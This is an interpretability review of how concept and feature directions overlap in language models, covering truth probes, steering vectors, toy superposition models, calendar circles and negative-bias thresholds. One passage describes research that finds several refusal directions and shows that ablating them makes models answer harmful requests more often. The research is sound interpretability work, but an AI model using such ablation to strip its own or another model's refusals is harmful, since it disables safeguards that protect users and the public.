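The two constructions can give cosine similarities with opposite signs. In the earlier example of features with directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the reading vectors that remove all crosstalk are (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25). Fitted classifiers will approach these vectors if the features vary independently and there is little other noise. The cosine similarity between the reading vectors is −0.6, while that between the mean differences is +0.6.

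In real models, the logistic regression direction and the mean difference sometimes point in nearly the same direction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares them for the same trait. Their average cosine similarity across layers was 0.94–0.99 for compassion in a Llama and a Qwen model and for honesty in the Llama model, but 0.80 for honesty in the Qwen model. Some of this agreement may come from logistic regression's usual penalty on large weights. If the groups are the same size, a strong enough penalty makes the classifier point along the mean difference, whatever $S$ is.

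The mean difference seems to be a better estimate than the logistic-regression direction of what a model itself adds to the activation. Marks and Tegmark derived both directions from statements about cities, then added each to a model's activations on false statements about Spanish words. They measured how far the model's answers moved towards those it gave for true statements. In LLaMA-2-13B, the logistic-regression direction moved the answers 13% of the way and the mean difference moved them 77%. In the 70-billion-parameter model, though, the figures were similar, at 55% and 58%.

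### Truth directions across datasets

Marks and Tegmark also looked at whether true and false statements separate along the same direction in different datasets. They judged this from plots and gave no cosine similarities or random baseline. One dataset had statements of the form "The city of X is in Y", and another had the same statements with "not" inserted. In LLaMA-2-13B, the directions for these two datasets were roughly opposite in early layers, orthogonal around layer 12, and aligned in later layers.

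Their explanation is that each direction mixes truth with another feature, such as a close association between two names. Suppose truth and association have orthogonal unit directions $t$ and $c$. True statements without "not" link associated names, so the mean difference between true and false statements is $t + c$. True statements with "not" link names that aren't associated, so the difference is $t - c$. These two vectors are orthogonal although both contain $t$ at full strength, so two probe directions can share a feature even when their cosine similarity is small. If association were twice as strong as truth, the cosine similarity would be −0.6, and if it were half as strong, +0.6. A model in which truth gradually becomes stronger relative to association across the layers would show the observed pattern.

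Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained logistic classifiers to predict whether a model's own answers were correct on seven tasks, from trivia to arithmetic. At layer 28 of Qwen2.5-7B, most pairs of classifiers had cosine similarities below 0.5, which they describe as near-orthogonal. One pair, for two trivia datasets, was above 0.7. They give no random baseline. Cosine similarities between random directions in that model's 3,584 dimensions have a standard deviation of about 0.017, so a value of 0.4 would be about 24 standard deviations from zero. "Orthogonal" therefore seems the wrong word for these angles, although the classifiers may still differ too much to be useful on each other's tasks.

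Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found much smaller cosine similarities at layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B, with most pairs of truth classifiers near zero. This paper also reports no random baseline. Yet a classifier trained on statements that are true by definition had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts, meaning that a random true statement had a 99% chance of scoring higher than a random false one. A single classifier trained on all the datasets also did well on every one, so a shared direction existed even though most pairs of separate classifiers looked orthogonal.

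The reason is that activations vary mainly along fewer than 200 of the 8,192 dimensions. Classifier weights in the other dimensions hardly affect any score, but they count fully in the cosine similarity. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the inner product by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test activations:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^T\,\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^T\,\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^T\,\Sigma\,w_B}}$$

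In the example of concepts A and B, using $S$ for $\Sigma$ gives ⅓, the same as the relative crosstalk. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variance in how well a classifier trained on one dataset worked on the other, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The close fit is less surprising given that the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two classifiers' scores on the test data. One of them was trained for that data and is nearly perfect on it, so any classifier with similar scores must also do well.

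The strength of the penalty used to fit the classifiers can also change the conclusions. In Llama models, classifiers for sycophantic lying (giving a false answer to agree with the user) were more similar to other truth classifiers before post-training than after it. In Qwen models, Ying and colleagues found this difference only with a much stronger penalty.

### Traits, emotions and other concepts

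The largest set of measured concept directions comes from *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov et al., 2026), which covers 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as warmth and coldness. The paper follows *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) in using a language model to write the examples. Each pair has 1,000 matched stories per side, and its direction is the difference between the two sides' average activations. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B at layers 21 and 22, except in the first and last rows. The first row covers three models, and the last gives the isotropic value for 4,096 dimensions.

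| Directions compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| The same concept, from two halves of its stories | 0.994–0.995 |
| Warmth–coldness and its nearest neighbour, empathy–indifference | 0.943 |
| Average within each of 15 families of related concepts | 0.38–0.76 |
| Warmth–coldness and the other 1,035 concepts (median) | 0.163 |
| Average within random sets of the concepts | about 0.07 |
| Random vectors (typical size) | 0.016 |

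Even the average for random sets of concepts understates the overlap, because the sign of each cosine depends on which opposite comes first, and positive and negative values cancel. Squared cosines avoid this problem. Scherbakov and colleagues report a participation ratio of 10.3 for the whole set at layer 25, which implies a root-mean-square cosine of about 0.31. That is about 20 times the value for random vectors in the model's full space, and about what one would expect from random vectors in ten dimensions.

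Much of this overlap comes from a few shared directions. The strongest runs roughly from good to bad and accounts for 24% of the vectors' total squared length. The collaboration–sabotage and earning–breaking trust vectors both lie close to it. Using opposites could also create overlap by itself. If two concepts and a shared opposite have orthogonal directions of equal length, subtracting the opposite from each concept gives two vectors with a cosine similarity of ½.

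Comparisons also need directions from the same layer. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) compared steering directions, which are added to activations to change behaviour, with their counterparts at other layers. In four models, the absolute cosine similarity was usually about 0.5 for layers two apart and near the level for random directions for layers eight apart. Low similarity between concepts measured at different layers may therefore reflect only the distance between the layers.

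High cosine similarities across layers are harder to dismiss. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares steering vectors for four kinds of cue in questions. As a baseline, it gives a standard deviation of 0.016–0.020 for cosine similarities between random isotropic vectors. In Gemma-3 12B, three of the four steering vectors had cosine similarities of 0.49–0.82 with each other, although they came from layers 12 to 41. The fourth was not aligned with them, and two smaller models showed no consistent pattern. Another set of vectors for the same cues, built at a single middle layer in each model, had average cosine similarities of 0.71–0.88 in all three models.

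### Which baseline is fair

Isotropic random vectors are too lenient a baseline for directions computed from real activations. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, use a stricter control for another purpose. They average 30 differences between randomly paired activations, which gives a direction with no intended meaning but the same covariance as the activations. If activations effectively use about 100 of 8,192 dimensions, such directions will typically overlap by about 0.1, instead of the 0.011 typical of isotropic vectors. This seems the right baseline for mean differences, since it is calculated the same way but without separating the activations by concept.

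Fitted classifiers need a different control, because $S^{-1}$ changes the covariance. One can shuffle the labels in each dataset, refit the classifiers and measure the angles again. With a weak penalty, classifiers fitted to shuffled labels point mostly along the directions in which activations vary least, whereas random differences point mostly along the directions in which activations vary most. Shuffling the labels also preserves any quirks of the dataset and fitting procedure. None of the truth-classifier comparisons above include this baseline.

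Noise lowers cosine similarities, so it also helps to know how similar two estimates of the same concept's direction are. A probe can be accurate even when its direction is unreliable. With only eight stories per side, Scherbakov and colleagues' directions separated unseen stories fairly well, with a median AUROC of 0.81–0.93 depending on the model, but two independent estimates of the same direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.39–0.47. At that sample size, two concepts with identical directions would have a measured cosine similarity of only about 0.4.

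Shared examples can also make directions look more similar than they are. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) measured emotion directions at layer 24 of a speech model and found that about a third of the apparent similarity between emotions came from using the same speakers for both. With different speakers, the anger and surprise directions had a cosine similarity of 0.60, which is high given that two anger directions reached only 0.65.

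### Orthogonality and independence under intervention

Even an accurately measured cosine of zero doesn't mean two directions are independent in the model. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, tested this with directions that control whether a model refuses harmful requests. They started with the usual direction $v$, the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts. They then used gradient descent to find a second direction $r$ that also controls refusal but is exactly orthogonal to $v$. Finally, they ablated one direction, removing its component from the activations at every layer, and measured how strongly the other appeared.

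At the layer where the removal happens, basic geometry guarantees that the reading along $r$ doesn't change:

$$r \cdot (x - v\,(v \cdot x)) = r \cdot x \quad \text{if } r \cdot v = 0$$

On 128 harmful prompts in Gemma 2 2B, ablating either of two orthogonal directions, $r$ and $v$, weakened the other in later layers. This can happen if, for example, a later neuron takes input from $v$ and writes its output along $r$, so that the amount of $r$ in later layers depends on the amount of $v$.

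Wollschläger and colleagues call two directions representationally independent if ablating one leaves the activation's cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer they examine. They searched for refusal directions while penalising changes in this similarity, and found several that nearly meet the condition. Ablating each one made models answer harmful requests more often than ablating random vectors did. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more together worked better than ablating the mean difference alone, which suggests that the directions affect partly separate mechanisms.

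A small cosine therefore rules out only direct crosstalk at one layer, and only if the model reads each feature along its own direction. But the effect on later layers isn't necessarily interference, because both vectors control refusal and computing one from the other might be useful. Wollschläger and colleagues also used $v$ to generate the target responses for their search, which makes a connection between $v$ and $r$ more likely. Their experiment is strong evidence that orthogonality doesn't imply independence, but it isn't evidence that superposition causes harmful crosstalk.

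*I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) proves that orthogonality doesn't imply statistical independence. For activations spread evenly over a unit sphere, readings along two orthogonal directions are uncorrelated, but if one reading is close to 1, the other must be close to 0. Forcing directions to be orthogonal also doesn't necessarily make interventions cleaner. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found overlaps between the directions for five personality traits, and making all five strictly orthogonal substantially weakened their effects on behaviour.

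### How researchers choose the concepts

All these angles depend on which concepts researchers choose. Scherbakov and colleagues chose concepts relevant to AI safety, so many describe good and bad conduct. The set also contains closely related concepts such as "correct code", "code without errors" and "working program", and adding more of these would raise the average overlap even if the model stayed the same. A set of chemical elements, verb tenses and musical genres could give quite different results.

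Qwen3-8B has 4,096 dimensions, so all 1,036 directions in this set could be orthogonal if the model had no other features to represent. Lack of space therefore can't explain the overlaps, and the large ones are more likely to come from shared meaning, or from the stories and the choice of opposites. The features most relevant to superposition are the many thousands that nobody has named, including rare ones whose labelled examples would be hard to collect. Their angles may well be different, as they were for rare features in Liu and colleagues' toy model, so a sample of prominent concepts could be misleading even if every angle in it were measured exactly.

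## Experiments on why related features overlap

Feature directions in language models are more organised than they would be under random packing, which would give features small overlaps unrelated to their meanings. Related features cluster, days and months form circles, some analogies form rough parallelograms, and the most frequently active SAE latents come in opposite pairs. Experiments with small networks suggest that much of this organisation reflects which features occur together in text, and that interference between such features can help a network read their values more accurately.

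### Clusters, circles, parallelograms and opposite pairs

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, grouped about 16,000 SAE latents from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, once by whether they were active in the same 256-token blocks of text and once by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors. The two groupings agreed 954 standard deviations more than they did after random shuffling. Latents that occur together therefore tend to point in similar directions. With so many latents, even a weak tendency could be many standard deviations from chance, so this figure is a poor measure of the tendency's strength.

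The circles come from *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024). Engels and colleagues grouped the decoder vectors of a GPT-2 sparse autoencoder into 1,000 clusters by cosine similarity, then examined the activations each cluster reconstructs. At layer 7, the clusters for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in calendar order. They also ranked all the clusters by how hard each is to split into simpler features that are independent or never occur together. The days ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th.

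If the twelve months are evenly spaced on a circle, neighbouring months have a cosine similarity of 0.87 in the plane of the circle, and months half a year apart have a cosine similarity of −1. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that SAEs tend to cover a curved structure with many partly redundant latents, so the SAE may add further overlap.

The evidence for parallelograms is weaker. In the classic example, the step from "man" to "woman" roughly matches the step from "king" to "queen". Li and colleagues searched for such patterns among SAE decoder vectors and at first found mostly noise. In the activations of Gemma-2-2B, the steps from Austria to Vienna and from Switzerland to Bern weren't parallel either, partly because one major direction tracked word length and "Switzerland" is a long word. The steps became much closer to parallel after they projected the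 activations onto directions that separate different relations well. They chose this projection to group word pairs with the same relation more tightly, so some improvement was to be expected.

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found opposite pairs among dense latents, which they define as latents active on more than 10% of tokens. For every pair of latents, they multiplied the cosine similarity of the encoder vectors by that of the decoder vectors, and they scored each latent by its highest product. Two latents with cosine similarities of −0.95 for both encoder and decoder would score 0.90. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. Near-duplicates would also score highly, but Sun and colleagues found none. When they removed the subspace that the dense latents span and trained a new SAE on what was left, far fewer dense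 latents appeared, so the underlying signal comes from the model.

The pairing probably comes from the SAE. A latent can't be negative, so it can only represent values on one side of the SAE's bias. If a quantity often varies in both directions, the SAE needs a second latent with the opposite decoder vector. Dorrell proved this for a quantity that varies along a single line in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026). With a weak sparsity penalty, the best SAE uses one latent if the quantity is at its minimum more than half the time, and two opposite latents otherwise. Dorrell also notes that the pairs disappear in SAEs whose latents can be negative. The pairs are therefore poor evidence that the model stores two different features in opposite directions.

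### Correlated features in the original toy model

In the standard account from toy models, independent sparse features spread out to minimise overlap, and a ReLU filters out much of the remaining interference. Elhage and colleagues also trained toy models on features that weren't independent. In some models, the features in a set were always active together, though their strengths varied independently. In others, at most one feature in a set could be active at a time.

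| Features | Dimensions | Learned arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Two pairs, partners always active together | 2 | Partners orthogonal |
| Two pairs, partners never active together | 2 | Partners opposite |
| Three pairs, partners always active together | 2 | Partners side by side |
| Two sets of ten, each always active together | 10 | Nearly orthogonal within each set |

The first two results make sense in terms of crosstalk. If two features never occur together, giving them opposite directions adds no error, because the ReLU removes the negative crosstalk. Any overlap between two features that always occur together distorts both readings whenever they appear.

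The third arrangement depends on how often the features are active. When they were active at most about 5% of the time, all six had separate directions, with partners next to each other. As they became more common, the model began to merge partners into a single direction for their sum and lost the difference between them. By about 25%, it had merged all three pairs.

Correlations can also determine which features overlap. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares the angles between class vectors across ten training runs per setting. With 30 classes in 10 dimensions, the cosine similarities from two runs had an average correlation of 0.17 when inputs were uncorrelated and 0.88 when they were globally correlated. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference, where features share space because they rarely occur together,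 from structural interference, where they share it because they are related.

These toy models don't fully explain the clusters in language models. Features that occurred together in the toy models became orthogonal when there was enough room, whereas co-occurring latents in Gemma tend to have similar directions.

### Superposition with realistic correlations

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues argue in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that the original toy models lacked the broad patterns of correlation found in real text. They used the words themselves as features so that they could include these patterns and still know the true features.

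They used text from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and kept the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding function words such as prepositions. Each sample recorded which of these words appeared in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, ignoring order and repetition. This gave about 1.6 million training samples. The network was a tied autoencoder, the same kind that Elhage and colleagues used, which encodes and decodes each word with the same vector.

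If $w_i$ is the vector for word $i$, and $f_i$ is 1 when the word is present and 0 when it is absent, the reconstruction is

$$\hat f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\underbrace{\|w_i\|^2 f_i}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \ne i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,f_j}_{\text{interference}} + b_i\Big)$$

If the words that contribute to the interference usually appear alongside word $i$, the interference is evidence that word $i$ is present. The standard account treats interference only as noise, which a network should keep small or filter out.

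A network with one hidden coordinate and two words shows when this evidence is worth using. Suppose the network can give the words either opposite directions, +1 and −1, or the same direction with length $1/\sqrt{2}$ each. The network has no bias, and its error is the squared error summed over the two readings.

| Words present | Opposite directions: readings | Error | Shared direction: readings | Error |
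|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 and 0 | 0 | ½ and ½ | ½ |
| Both | 0 and 0 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 0 |

With the shared direction, each word supplies half of its own reading and interference from the other supplies the rest. This is exactly right when both are present and wrong when only one is. The shared direction has the lower average error if

$$\tfrac12 P(\text{exactly one}) < 2\,P(\text{both})$$

which means that more than a fifth of the texts containing either word contain both.

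Sharing also uses smaller weights. The squared lengths of the two vectors add up to 1 when they share a direction and 2 when they point in opposite directions. Many networks, including most language models, are trained with weight decay, which penalises large weights. This penalty can favour sharing even when the errors are similar.

Prieto and colleagues derive the same result for many words. Suppose that correlations confine the data, after subtracting its average, to an $m$-dimensional subspace, and that the autoencoder has $m$ hidden dimensions and no ReLU. The best $W^TW$ is then the projection onto that subspace, which reconstructs every sample exactly. Measured from the average, the interference in each reading equals $(1-\|w_i\|^2)f_i$, which added to the signal $\|w_i\|^2f_i$ gives exactly $f_i$. The squared lengths of all the vectors add up to $m$. Filtering needs vectors with lengths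 close to one, so their squared lengths add up to roughly the number of words. For 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, the total is 1,000 for the projection and about 10,000 for filtering.

Real text fits in such a subspace only approximately. The remaining variation still causes false readings, which a ReLU and a negative bias can reduce. The two ways of handling interference can therefore operate in the same network and even on the same word.

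### From circles to opposite pairs

To see when a network uses each method, Prieto and colleagues built artificial data with 12 features, one for each month. For each sample, they picked a point in the year and made features for nearby months more likely to be active. They then trained autoencoders with different numbers of hidden dimensions.

With fewer than six dimensions, the autoencoder with a ReLU arranged the features in a circle, as an autoencoder without a ReLU did. With six to ten, it mostly switched to opposite pairs and used the ReLU to remove negative crosstalk. Six dimensions are just enough to hold 12 features in opposite pairs. With 12 dimensions, every feature had its own orthogonal direction. The correlations in the data were the same throughout, so they determined the arrangement only when dimensions were scarce.

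The autoencoders trained on Wikipedia followed a similar pattern. With 200 hidden dimensions for 10,000 words, the word vectors formed clear clusters such as verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, as expected from the argument about weight size. They judged the clusters from two-dimensional maps, which can exaggerate how separate clusters are, although three mapping methods gave similar results.

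The months formed a circle in an autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions. This pattern was already in the data, where January appears with December and February more often than with August. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance, also produced a circle when applied to the month data alone. Seasonal words such as "summer" lay near the months they occur with. The months became orthogonal at a smaller hidden-layer width than the Roman numerals did, probably because months are more common, which makes it more useful to store them accurately.

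In an autoencoder with 800 dimensions, a readout without a ReLU could recover the 522 most frequent words to a chosen standard, while 4,073 others needed the ReLU. Prieto and colleagues count the 522 as cases of linear superposition, in which a linear readout is enough even though directions overlap. But this count doesn't show how many words benefit from interference, because a word with a nearly orthogonal direction would also pass the test, and frequent words are the most likely to have one.

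A more direct test compares the autoencoder's reading of a word in context with its reading of the word alone. The autoencoder barely detected "Beatles" when it was the only word present, but in real samples its output explained more than half the variance in whether "Beatles" appeared. Interference improved the reading in 81% of the samples that contained the word. For "mbar", a unit of air pressure that appears with words like "barometric", interference improved the reading in every sample that contained it.

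### December and Christmas

The word "Christmas" shows both the benefit and the drawback of overlap. When it appeared alone, the trained autoencoder gave it a value of only 0.2 instead of the correct 1. Words such as "December" and "day" supplied much of the rest. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the vector for "Christmas" has a squared length of 0.6, its inner products with "December" and "day" are both 0.4, and the bias is −0.4.

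| Words present | Signal | Interference | Reading of "Christmas" | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christmas, December, day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Christmas, December | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Christmas | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| December | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| December, day | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |

Adding "December" to a text that contains "Christmas" raises the reading from 0.2 to 0.6, which is closer to the true value. "December" alone causes no error, because the bias cancels its contribution. The overlap can reduce accuracy when one appears without the other. A text that mentions Christmas in an unrelated context gives a reading of 0.2, so the network barely detects it. A text about another day in December gives 0.4, although Christmas is absent.

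In the trained autoencoder, interference improved the reading in 81% of the samples containing "Christmas". The contributions of all twelve months nearly cancelled out, so a text that listed every month wouldn't produce a strong false reading. Training on ordinary text favours this arrangement because the interference helps with common combinations and rarely causes failures.

### Overlap without a shortage of space

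Related directions can also overlap when there is plenty of room. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied word-embedding models such as word2vec. These models learn vectors whose inner products approximate a normalised measure of how often words occur together. Suppose that this measure depends only on the number of months between two months. In a 12-by-12 table of its values, each row is then the previous row moved along by one place. If the values also fall smoothly with distance, the strongest patterns in the table are a sine wave and a cosine wave with a period of one year. These give month $k$ the coordinates

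$$(\cos 30k^\circ,\ \sin 30k^\circ)$$

which lie on a circle.

This derivation assumes at least as many dimensions as the model needs to reproduce the whole table, so the circle doesn't depend on compression. Prieto and colleagues' autoencoder behaves differently because it has to tell words apart, and orthogonal vectors are best for that when there are enough dimensions. A word-embedding model instead has to reproduce how words are associated, which requires related words to have overlapping vectors. A language model might benefit from doing both. Overlap between related features therefore isn't evidence of superposition by itself.

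Karkada and colleagues also removed all co-occurrences between months from Wikipedia statistics and then computed 1,000-dimensional vectors for 25,000 words. The months (leaving out "May", which has other meanings) still formed a circle in the right order, because words such as "ski" and "beach" carry enough information about the season to determine where each month belongs. Two features can therefore have overlapping directions because they occur with the same other features, even if they never occur with each other.

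The predicted shapes also matched the internal representations of large language models. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries and uses it to explain why language models' representations of celestial objects are arranged in a sphere.

### Autoencoders and transformers

The main weakness of the bag-of-words experiments is that a tied autoencoder is much simpler than a transformer. The autoencoder uses the same vector to write and read each word, whereas a transformer can read a feature with a separate vector that avoids some of the crosstalk. The autoencoder also reconstructs its input instead of predicting the next token, and its features are single words.

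Prieto and colleagues found that longer text samples had stronger shared patterns, which let a linear readout reproduce more of the autoencoder's output. The correlations within twenty paragraphs of text may be much stronger than those among the features active at a single token in a language model.

Clusters and a circle of months also appeared in a small transformer trained on WikiText-103. However, this transformer had to list every word that had appeared so far, which is close to the autoencoder's task, and it used the same vectors for input and output. The experiment therefore extends the result to another architecture, but not to next-token prediction.

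Some circles have a different cause. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add whole numbers modulo 113, so that 113 counts as 0. Each pair of numbers appeared only once, so the numbers were uncorrelated. The network still learned circles, because sines and cosines are useful for this kind of addition. Keeping only the directions for these sines and cosines left accuracy at 94%, and removing them reduced it to 3%. Prieto and colleagues call these value-coding features because the position along a direction represents a quantity, whereas presence-coding features indicate whether something, such as a word, is there.

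Engels and colleagues thought language models might use their calendar circles in a similar way. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. At the starting day's token, they changed the activation's position on the circle to that of another day and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the questions. In early layers, this affected the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's entire activation at that token.

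This shows that the models can read the starting day from the circle alone, but not that they add by moving around it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation from such a question into a plain addition prompt, the model output the sum in over 60% of cases (sometimes with an extra 100) and never output a month. The model combines the two inputs at layer 18, but the circle for the answer becomes reliably detectable only at layers 22–25.

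Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, also found little sign that the weekday circle in Llama-3.1-8B represents a continuous quantity. Adding a clock time to a sentence moved a day's activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44–60 degrees apart. Pushing the activation partway towards the next day had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted. Seven separate features with correlated directions would fit these results better than a single feature that encodes a continuous value. Correlations in text therefore seem the more likely origin of the calendar circles, although this evidence comes from one family of models and doesn't rule out that some computation also favours them.

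### When a high cosine is a defect

Whether interference between two features is harmful depends on how often they occur together as well as on their cosine similarity. If they usually occur together, the crosstalk may improve both readings, but the same overlap produces false readings when they occur separately. The average squared cosine and the leverage ratio count both kinds of overlap as crosstalk. Penalising high cosines between SAE latents could likewise push apart directions that really overlap in the model.

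A better test would measure how other active features change the error in each reading on ordinary text, as Prieto and colleagues did for "Beatles" and "Christmas". It should include texts where the feature being read is absent, since false positives occur there. Running this test on a language model would require knowing the true features and how the model reads them.

Interference that lowers average error can still be a problem for people who want to interpret or control a model. In the autoencoder with 200 dimensions, even words whose presence it reconstructed poorly had vectors in sensible clusters, so the position of such a word's vector may reflect little more than its general topic. If the directions for "December" and "Christmas" overlap, adding the "December" direction to an activation also raises the reading of "Christmas". This makes it harder to tell whether a particular text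 mentions Christmas, even if the overlap helps the network on most texts.

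## Negative biases and activation thresholds

Overlap between feature directions can produce false readings of absent features, even if it lowers the network's average error. A neuron can suppress small false readings with a negative bias. It computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot h + b)$, where $w$ is its vector of input weights and $b$ its bias, so when $b$ is negative the neuron stays off until $w \cdot h$ exceeds $-b$. Large negative biases in a trained model could therefore be a sign that it suppresses false readings, though thresholds have other uses.

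### The bias in the toy model

The toy model writes and reads each feature with the same vector. Suppose that every vector has squared length $a$, and that the largest cosine similarity between any two of them is a positive number $c$. When one feature is active at strength 1, its own reading is $a$ and the largest crosstalk is $ac$. A bias of $-ac$ cancels this crosstalk, and the ReLU removes whatever is now below zero. The bias also lowers the true reading to $a(1-c)$, but longer vectors can restore it to 1. This requires

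$$a = \frac{1}{1-c}, \qquad b = -\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Neighbouring directions in the pentagon have $c = 0.31$, so the vectors need a length of 1.20 and the bias is −0.45.

| Strength of the active feature | Its reading, no bias | Its reading, with bias | Neighbour's reading, no bias | Neighbour's reading, with bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |

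The correction is exact when a feature is absent or fully present. Intermediate strengths come out too low, and those below 0.31 come out as zero. The toy model's features vary continuously between 0 and 1, so training has to compromise between removing crosstalk and preserving weak signals.

Elhage and colleagues show the same tradeoff in the model's loss. For inputs with exactly one feature active, at full strength, the loss is

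$$\sum_i I_i\big(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(\|W_i\|^2 + b_i)\big)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j \cdot W_i + b_j)^2$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The first sum is the error in the active feature, and the second is the crosstalk in all the others. A negative bias reduces the second sum and, unless the vectors grow, increases the first. On inputs with no active features, negative biases cost nothing, whereas positive ones cause errors.

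In a trained model with 20 features and five dimensions, the biases were zero for features with orthogonal directions. They were positive for features the model had dropped, because the best guess for a dropped feature is its average value. At high sparsity, negative biases appeared along with positive overlaps between feature directions.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) extended the construction to any number of features in two dimensions, provided exactly one is fully active at a time. The directions are evenly spaced around a circle, so neighbours get closer as features are added.

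| Features in the plane | Cosine similarity of neighbours | Length of each vector | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.31 | 1.2 | −0.45 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 2.3 | −4.2 |
| 100 | 0.998 | 22.5 | −506 |

Packing features more tightly therefore requires the vectors to be longer and the biases to be more negative. It also makes readings sensitive to small disturbances. With 100 features, a disturbance 0.2% as long as the activation can change a reading by a full unit.

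A threshold works best when one feature is present and the other is absent, because it only has to separate high readings from low ones. It is much less useful when both are present and each raises the other's reading. Rare, independent features are seldom present together, so thresholds can remove most of the crosstalk between them.

### How high the threshold has to be

Realistically, many features are active at once. If 50 features are active at strength 1 along random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the crosstalk in a reading has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{50/4096}$, or about 0.11. A threshold of 0.5 is about 4.5 standard deviations above zero, so an average of about 0.3 out of 100,000 inactive features would exceed it.

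This result depends strongly on the overlaps. If their variance is four times the random value, as it was among the frequent latents in Nanda's dictionary, the standard deviation doubles to 0.22 and about 1,200 inactive features exceed the threshold. A higher threshold reduces the number of false activations but misses more of the active features:

| Threshold | False activations, random overlaps | Active features missed | False activations, four times the variance | Active features missed |
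|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | fewer than 0.001 | 1,200 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 330 | 1.8 |
| 0.7 | fewer than 0.001 | 0.2 | 77 | 4.4 |
| 0.8 | fewer than 0.001 | 1.8 | 15 | 9.1 |

If crosstalk has a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each feature is active with probability $p$, the threshold with the fewest total errors is

$$t = \frac{1}{2} + \sigma^2 \ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

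Here that is 0.59 for random overlaps and 0.87 for overlaps twice as large. At 0.87, there would still be about 4 false activations and 14 missed features. In this example, a threshold alone therefore works well for random overlaps but poorly for the larger ones. Later layers might correct some of the remaining errors.

These estimates are too low if features that occur together have overlapping directions. The threshold doesn't remove crosstalk from the readings of active features. If a neuron subtracts 0.5 and doubles the result to restore full signals to 1, it also doubles the crosstalk in those signals, from 0.11 to 0.22.

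Transformers usually rescale the activation before each MLP layer, often by dividing it by the root-mean-square of its coordinates. If the activation consists of $k$ unit features in random directions, this root-mean-square is about $\sqrt{k/d}$, the same as the standard deviation of the crosstalk. For a neuron with input weights of length one, a bias of −4.5 then sets the threshold at 4.5 standard deviations of crosstalk, however many features are active. A single bias can therefore keep the rate of false activations steady as $k$ grows, although the neuron misses more true signals.

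### Weight norms and biases in Pythia

Gurnee and colleagues looked for the toy model's combination of large weights and negative biases in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each MLP neuron, they multiplied the length of its input weight vector by its input bias. The early layers differed strikingly from the later ones, with the large weights and large negative biases that the toy model predicts. The researchers took this to suggest that the first quarter of the MLP layers uses substantially more superposition than the rest.

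The product is an imperfect measure of a threshold. A neuron with weights of length 4 and a bias of −1 has the same product as one with weights of length 1 and a bias of −4, but the first turns on when the activation along its direction reaches 0.25, and the second only when it reaches 4. The ratio of bias to length would measure the threshold more directly. The formula Gurnee and colleagues give for the product in the circle construction is actually for the bias alone. The error doesn't affect their prediction, since the product and the bias both become more negative as features are added.

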